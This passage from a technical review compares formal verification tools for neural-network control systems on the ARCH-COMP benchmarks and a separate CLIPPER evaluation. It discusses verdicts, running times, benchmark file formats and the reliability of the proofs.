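- **The initial set.** The lead car starts between 90 and 110 m with a speed between 32 and 32.2 m/s. The following car starts between 10 and 11 m with a speed between 30 and 30.2 m/s. Both accelerations start at 0.
- **The timing.** The control period is 0.1 s, so a run of 5 s has 50 periods.
- **The unsafe set.** The distance must be at least 10 + 1.4v_e, so a state is unsafe if x_l − x_e − 1.4v_e < 10. This is a single linear inequality in the states, a form that zonotope and star-set tools can check directly.

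NNV takes these items as a NonLinearODE plant with six states and one command, a NonlinearNNCS object that connects the plant to the network, and a list of settings for the run. CORA's *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* gives a similar example for the unicycle, using the class neurNetContrSys. The immrax documentation describes a class, NNCSystem, that takes a plant and a network. For a continuous-time plant, immrax updates the command continuously, so it does not use the control period of 0.1 s.

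In CLIPPER's plant equation, the matrix B becomes the column (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2) because the command acts only on the following car's acceleration. As with the pendulum, Euler steps delay the command's effect, which reaches the car's speed after two steps and its position after three.

Two tools that report results for "adaptive cruise control" may have solved different problems. In the competition's version, the smallest initial distance is 79 m and the largest required distance is 52.3 m, which leaves a margin of at least 26.7 m. Tran and colleagues used the same plant equations, but the following car starts between 30 and 31 m and the lead car between 90 and 92 m. Their smallest margin is 6.3 m, and their lead car also starts at a lower speed and brakes with a command of −5.

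### Benchmark files

No common file format describes a whole closed loop. Sasaki and colleagues share the plants as plain code, such as MATLAB functions, and the specifications as a text file. They provide the networks as ONNX files, as MATLAB data files, and in the format used by the benchmark's proposer. Only the TORA controllers with sigmoid and tanh units lack an ONNX version.

An ONNX file contains the network but not the control period, the order in which the plant's states reach the network, or any scaling outside the network. Each team has to take these from the description and enter them in its own tool. The published descriptions leave room for mistakes:

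- For the quadrotor, the competition's text requires the altitude to reach a band around 1 and remain there within a time horizon of 5 s. Akinwande and colleagues encode only the requirement to reach the band at some step.
- For VerticalCAS, the text says that the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation falls by one each second, but the printed equation adds one.
- For CartPole, the formula for the pole's moment of inertia gives 0.0101 with the stated mass and length, but the listed value is 0.0105.
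- For TORA's sigmoid controller, the two papers scale the output differently, as described earlier. A scaling layer inside the network file would have prevented this.

VNN-LIB is a standard machine-readable format for specifying the input set and the property to prove for networks without a plant. Sasaki and colleagues propose a similar standard for closed loops, which would specify the initial set and the type of property, such as avoiding or reaching a set. They also suggest putting the connection between plant and controller, the control period and the specification in a single file, so that tools could run a benchmark automatically and new teams could join more easily.

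## How much do the tools prove on shared benchmarks?

The ARCH-COMP category for neural network control systems ran for the eighth time in 2026, with four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Its 12 benchmarks contain 23 *instances*, because some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions. The tools settled 21 instances, proving 14 and finding counterexamples for 7. These 21 include the eight simplified instances of VerticalCAS. The two open instances are spacecraft docking and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole.

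### How the competition works

Each team prepares its own tool and submits it as a Docker image, a package containing the program and everything it needs to run. The images all run on the same machine, which has a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. The code and results are public. Sasaki and colleagues caution that the times also depend on each tool's programming language, such as MATLAB for CORA and Julia for JuliaReach. The published machine specification lists no graphics processor, although CROWN-Reach and immrax can use one.

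The organisers do not rank the tools. Participants agree on the benchmarks in an online forum that anyone can join, and Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the compromises reached there may favour some tools. CORA has results for all 23 instances, CROWN-Reach for 22, JuliaReach for 17 and immrax for 6. A missing result can mean that a team did not try an instance or that it tried and failed. For example, JuliaReach could not verify the navigation controller with ordinary training, but its table omits that controller and the failure is reported only in the text.

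### Results in 2026

The table gives verdicts and times in seconds for 13 instances. The other ten belong to VerticalCAS and the navigation benchmark, covered earlier. A dash means the tool has no result. The immrax results are for a different loop, in which the controller reacts continuously.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.5 | verified, 0.1 |
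| TORA, sigmoid | verified, 4.7 | verified, 7.1 | verified, 0.1 | verified, 0.04 |
| TORA, tanh | verified, 2.4 | verified, 5.9 | verified, 0.1 | verified, 0.04 |
| TORA, stay in a box | verified, 9.0 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 65.6 | – |
| Unicycle | verified, 8.0 | verified, 10.5 | verified, 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | verified, 4.1 | verified, 0.6 | verified, 4.1 | falsified, 0.03 |
| Attitude control | verified, 5.2 | verified, 3.2 | verified, 7.2 | falsified, 0.9 (disputed) |
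| Quadrotor | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Double pendulum, less robust | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67 | verified, 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, more robust | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | falsified, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | falsified, 1.9 | – |
| Docking | unknown, 95 | – | unknown | – |
| CartPole | verified for a smaller initial set, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

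CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each verify six of these instances in less than 11 s: cruise control, the two TORA controllers with a goal to reach, the unicycle, the single pendulum and attitude control.

Refuting a specification is also quick. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both refute the double pendulum's more robust controller from the corner of the initial set where all four states equal 1.3. JuliaReach's run leaves the permitted range within eighteen control periods, or 0.36 s. For the airplane, JuliaReach starts from the upper corner and finds a violation within 0.7 s. At that corner, the airplane's three orientation angles start at 1, the maximum the specification allows. A counterexample from a corner refutes the specification for the whole initial set, but it does not show how many other starting states fail.

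### The quadrotor and the double pendulum

The quadrotor starts at an altitude between −0.4 and 0.4 and must climb to between 0.94 and 1.06. Its three position coordinates and three velocities each start within an interval of width 0.8, while the angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. CORA verified this instance in 33 s, and its developers mention no splitting. CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long because it divided the initial set into 1,024 pieces, splitting each position coordinate into eight parts and one of the velocities into two.

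JuliaReach proved the property only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004, a hundredth of the original range in each of the six coordinates. That run took 10 s. Covering the original set would take a trillion boxes of this size, or about 300,000 years of computing at 10 s per box.

The tools rank in the opposite order on the double pendulum. Its two links start 57 to 74 degrees from upright and are falling at 1.0 to 1.3 radians per second. The less robust controller must keep all four states between −1.7 and 2 for 1 s. CROWN-Reach verified this in 67 s with 225 pieces, and JuliaReach in 825 s with 72 pieces. CORA stopped after 5.6 s without a verdict.

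Sasaki and colleagues do not explain CORA's result, but a possible reason is that approximating the equations over a wide set produces a large error, because they contain squared velocities and fractions whose denominators depend on the angle between the links. Splitting the set reduces this error, and with four uncertain coordinates the number of pieces stays manageable. CORA can also split sets, and did so to verify the navigation controller that had ordinary training. Its "unknown" on the double pendulum may therefore reflect the chosen settings more than a limit of its method.

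### Docking and CartPole

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures on docking to its nonlinear specification, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. But a tool that accepts only linear conditions could check a slightly stricter version. This version would replace the distance √(s_x² + s_y²) with (s_x + s_y)/√2, which is never larger, and the circle of permitted velocities with an octagon inside it. The resulting eight linear inequalities together imply the original limit, and every starting state still satisfies them if the octagon has corners on the diagonals.

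The narrow margin is probably a greater obstacle. At the worst corner of the initial set, an enclosure that overestimates the speed by 2% touches the unsafe set. The speed limit also falls as the spacecraft approaches. If the spacecraft kept moving inwards from that corner at its initial speed of 0.396, the limit would fall to 0.371 after 40 s, so the controller has to slow it down. CORA's enclosure grows rapidly over the run and cannot stay within that margin. Halving the initial range of velocities, as JuliaReach did for its proof, raises the smallest initial margin from 0.007 to 0.205.

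CartPole requires precision over a much longer run. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within 0.1 of zero. Between 8 and 10 s, the position, the angle and the pole's angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The controller acts every 0.02 s, so a tool must follow the loop through 400 control periods before the requirement begins and another 100 while it applies.

In a simple model, the true states shrink by 2% per control period and the tool adds an error e each period. The enclosure then settles at a half-width of 50e, so the proof succeeds only if e is below about 0.00002. If the controller acted every 0.1 s and the states shrank equally fast per second, the half-width would settle at only about 10e.

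CORA verified CartPole after reducing the radius of the initial set to 40% in each of the four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Covering the full set would take 81 boxes of this size, or about five hours at 227 s each, but boxes away from the centre might be harder to verify or might contain real violations. Sasaki and colleagues don't report trying this. CROWN-Reach's table lists "unknown" for an instance called "Balancing", which is presumably CartPole.

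### Changes since 2024

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used the same 12 benchmarks and the same type of machine in 2025, so the 2025 and 2026 results are directly comparable. All four tools that returned in 2026 gave the same verdict on every instance as they had the year before. NNV did not return, but other tools also settled all 15 instances that it had settled in 2025. NNV often had to split more finely than its competitors. For the single pendulum in 2025, it used 1,400 pieces and took 99 s, whereas JuliaReach used 12 pieces and took 11 s.

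The largest changes in running time came from JuliaReach, whose developers had rewritten its Taylor-model libraries.

| JuliaReach instance | 2025 (s) | 2026 (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust | 2,399 | 825 |
| TORA, stay in a box | 232 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| Attitude control | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, trained on sets | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Docking, smaller initial set | 4.5 | 7.5 |

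The four slowest proofs became two to four times faster, but the last three instances in the table became slower. The developers rewrote the libraries partly because recent changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code considerably, so some of the gain may only make up for that slowdown.

Short running times vary from year to year even without such a rewrite. CORA took 2.7 s to refute the airplane benchmark in 2025 and 6.8 s in 2026, and immrax's times roughly doubled on four of its six instances. A gap of a few seconds between two tools is therefore weak evidence that one is faster.

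The suite dates from 2024, when Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues added two benchmarks and changed the specifications of three others (*ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). Verification results still improved on the previous year's, and some tools became up to ten times faster. One newcomer, the statistical tool GoTube, did not return.

| Edition | Tools | Change to the benchmarks | Change in verdicts from the previous year |
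|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach, NNV | Two added, three changed | Improved |
| 2025 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach, NNV | None | One more instance verified, by CORA |
| 2026 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach | None | None |

The category began in 2019, but the tools have run on common hardware only since 2023, so running times from the first four editions are not comparable in the same way. Verisig and ReachNN took part in earlier years but no longer do.

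The lack of new verdicts is weak evidence that the tools have stopped improving, because the suite has only two open instances left. It can still reveal faster proofs. Sasaki and colleagues kept the suite unchanged so that the community could track progress, and they suggest larger networks and more demanding specifications for future editions.

### CLIPPER's evaluation

CLIPPER has not taken part in the competition. In a September 2026 preprint, its developers, Akinwande and colleagues, compared it with five other tools on 12 instances from the 2025 suite. They discretized every continuous plant with Euler steps, which can itself change the verdict. By their count, CLIPPER solved 10 instances, CORA 8, immrax 7, and CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify 4 each. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify could attempt only the 4 they solved, mainly because they accept only ReLU controllers.

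"Solved" covers two kinds of result. On eight instances, the specification appears to hold, and a tool has to prove that it does. On the other four, sampled runs suggest that the specification fails, and a tool only has to finish computing an enclosure. The tools' results look different when the two kinds are counted separately.

| Tool | Specifications proved (of 8) | Enclosures computed (of 4) | Total |
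|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| CORA | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| immrax | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| OvertPoly | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| OVERTVerify | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 | 3 | 4 |

CLIPPER has one more actual proof than CORA, for attitude control. Every tool in the table except CROWN-Reach has one proof that is in doubt, for the TORA controller that must keep the system in a box. A short calculation earlier showed that the stated Euler model violates this specification.

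CLIPPER's speed advantage is clearer against OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, the two solvers it builds on. It was 3.5 to more than 1,000 times faster than they were on the instances they support. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle (13 s against 79 s) and on both navigation controllers, and it produced the tightest final enclosure on six instances, compared with two for CLIPPER. No tool in the comparison verified the quadrotor or docking benchmarks.

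The main limitation is that CLIPPER's developers ran all the tools themselves, whereas competition teams run their own. To make the comparison fairer, the developers checked every setting against the tools' competition scripts. They found that they had used one default configuration for CORA throughout, so they reran it with the settings for each benchmark. They also gave immrax the same split of the unicycle's initial heading that CLIPPER uses. But the CORA and CROWN-Reach teams had chosen their settings for continuous plants, and those settings may not suit Euler steps. CROWN-Reach also needed changes to its source code to run in discrete time.

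CORA's results varied greatly with the set-up. In the competition, its developers verified attitude control in 5 s and the quadrotor in 33 s, and refuted the airplane's specification in 7 s. In CLIPPER's evaluation, CORA was inconclusive on all three. For the airplane, this may be partly because Akinwande and colleagues bypassed CORA's usual search for counterexamples to time the computation of enclosures.

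The comparison omits JuliaReach and NNV, which both took part in the 2025 competition. Akinwande and colleagues included only participants that allow discrete-time analysis, yet NNV's documentation lists a class for nonlinear discrete-time plants. The evaluation therefore supports only the conclusion that CLIPPER is competitive with CORA on these discretised plants and much faster than the earlier solvers that encode the whole loop as a mixed-integer program. CLIPPER cannot analyse the original continuous plants directly, so the evaluation does not show how it would compare on them.

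### How far to trust a verdict

The teams tune their tools for each benchmark. CORA's developers adjusted its parameters to balance precision against computing time. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 0.000000001 for the single pendulum to 0.5 for docking, and its developers also chose how to split each initial set. If the tool is sound, tuning cannot make it verify a false specification, because every setting gives a valid enclosure. But the published times don't include the work of finding good settings, and an engineer with a new system may get several "unknown" results before getting a proof.

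Results for reduced initial sets can also mislead. CORA's table marks CartPole as verified, with only an asterisk to show that the initial set was smaller. JuliaReach's table instead lists docking and the quadrotor as unknown, although the tool proved both for smaller sets. The times listed for these two, 7.5 and 9.5 s, match the successful runs on the smaller sets, so they do not show how long JuliaReach ran on the original problems.

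Rounding error is another gap in these proofs. Computers store most numbers approximately, so a strict proof has to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Sasaki and colleagues describe JuliaReach's plant solver as a sound algorithm based on interval arithmetic, which can round this way. They do not say whether the other tools do so, or whether JuliaReach does when it analyses the network. Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the margins in these benchmarks, so they are unlikely to change many verdicts. They matter most for long runs and narrow margins.

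Counterexamples also need careful interpretation. CORA and JuliaReach double-check violating runs, as explained earlier, but CROWN-Reach's developers describe its counterexamples as ordinary simulations. However, CORA reached the same verdict on all seven falsified instances.

Agreement between tools is the best available check on programming errors, because none of the tool descriptions mentions a proof that a separate program could verify. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all agree on 14 of the 21 settled instances, and two of them agree on the other 7. They use different kinds of sets and different plant solvers, so the same bug is unlikely to affect all three. But they start from the same benchmark descriptions, so agreement would not reveal a mistake in the plant's equations or the network file. The proofs for reduced initial sets on CartPole and docking each come from a single tool,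 so they lack this check.

The 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues has the same conflict between table and text over immrax's verdict on attitude control as the 2026 report, mentioned earlier. The 2025 discussion adds that immrax found counterexamples on both attitude control and the single pendulum. Both reports describe a violating run for the pendulum, but neither describes one for attitude control.

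The benchmark's wording may have caused the confusion. The system is first required not to reach an unsafe set, but the stated aim is then to show that the specification "does not hold". A team that took "specification" to mean reaching the unsafe set could have recorded a successful safety proof as "falsified". In CLIPPER's evaluation, immrax also proved the discretised version safe. This makes a labelling error more plausible, but settling the question for the continuous-feedback version would require rerunning the published code.
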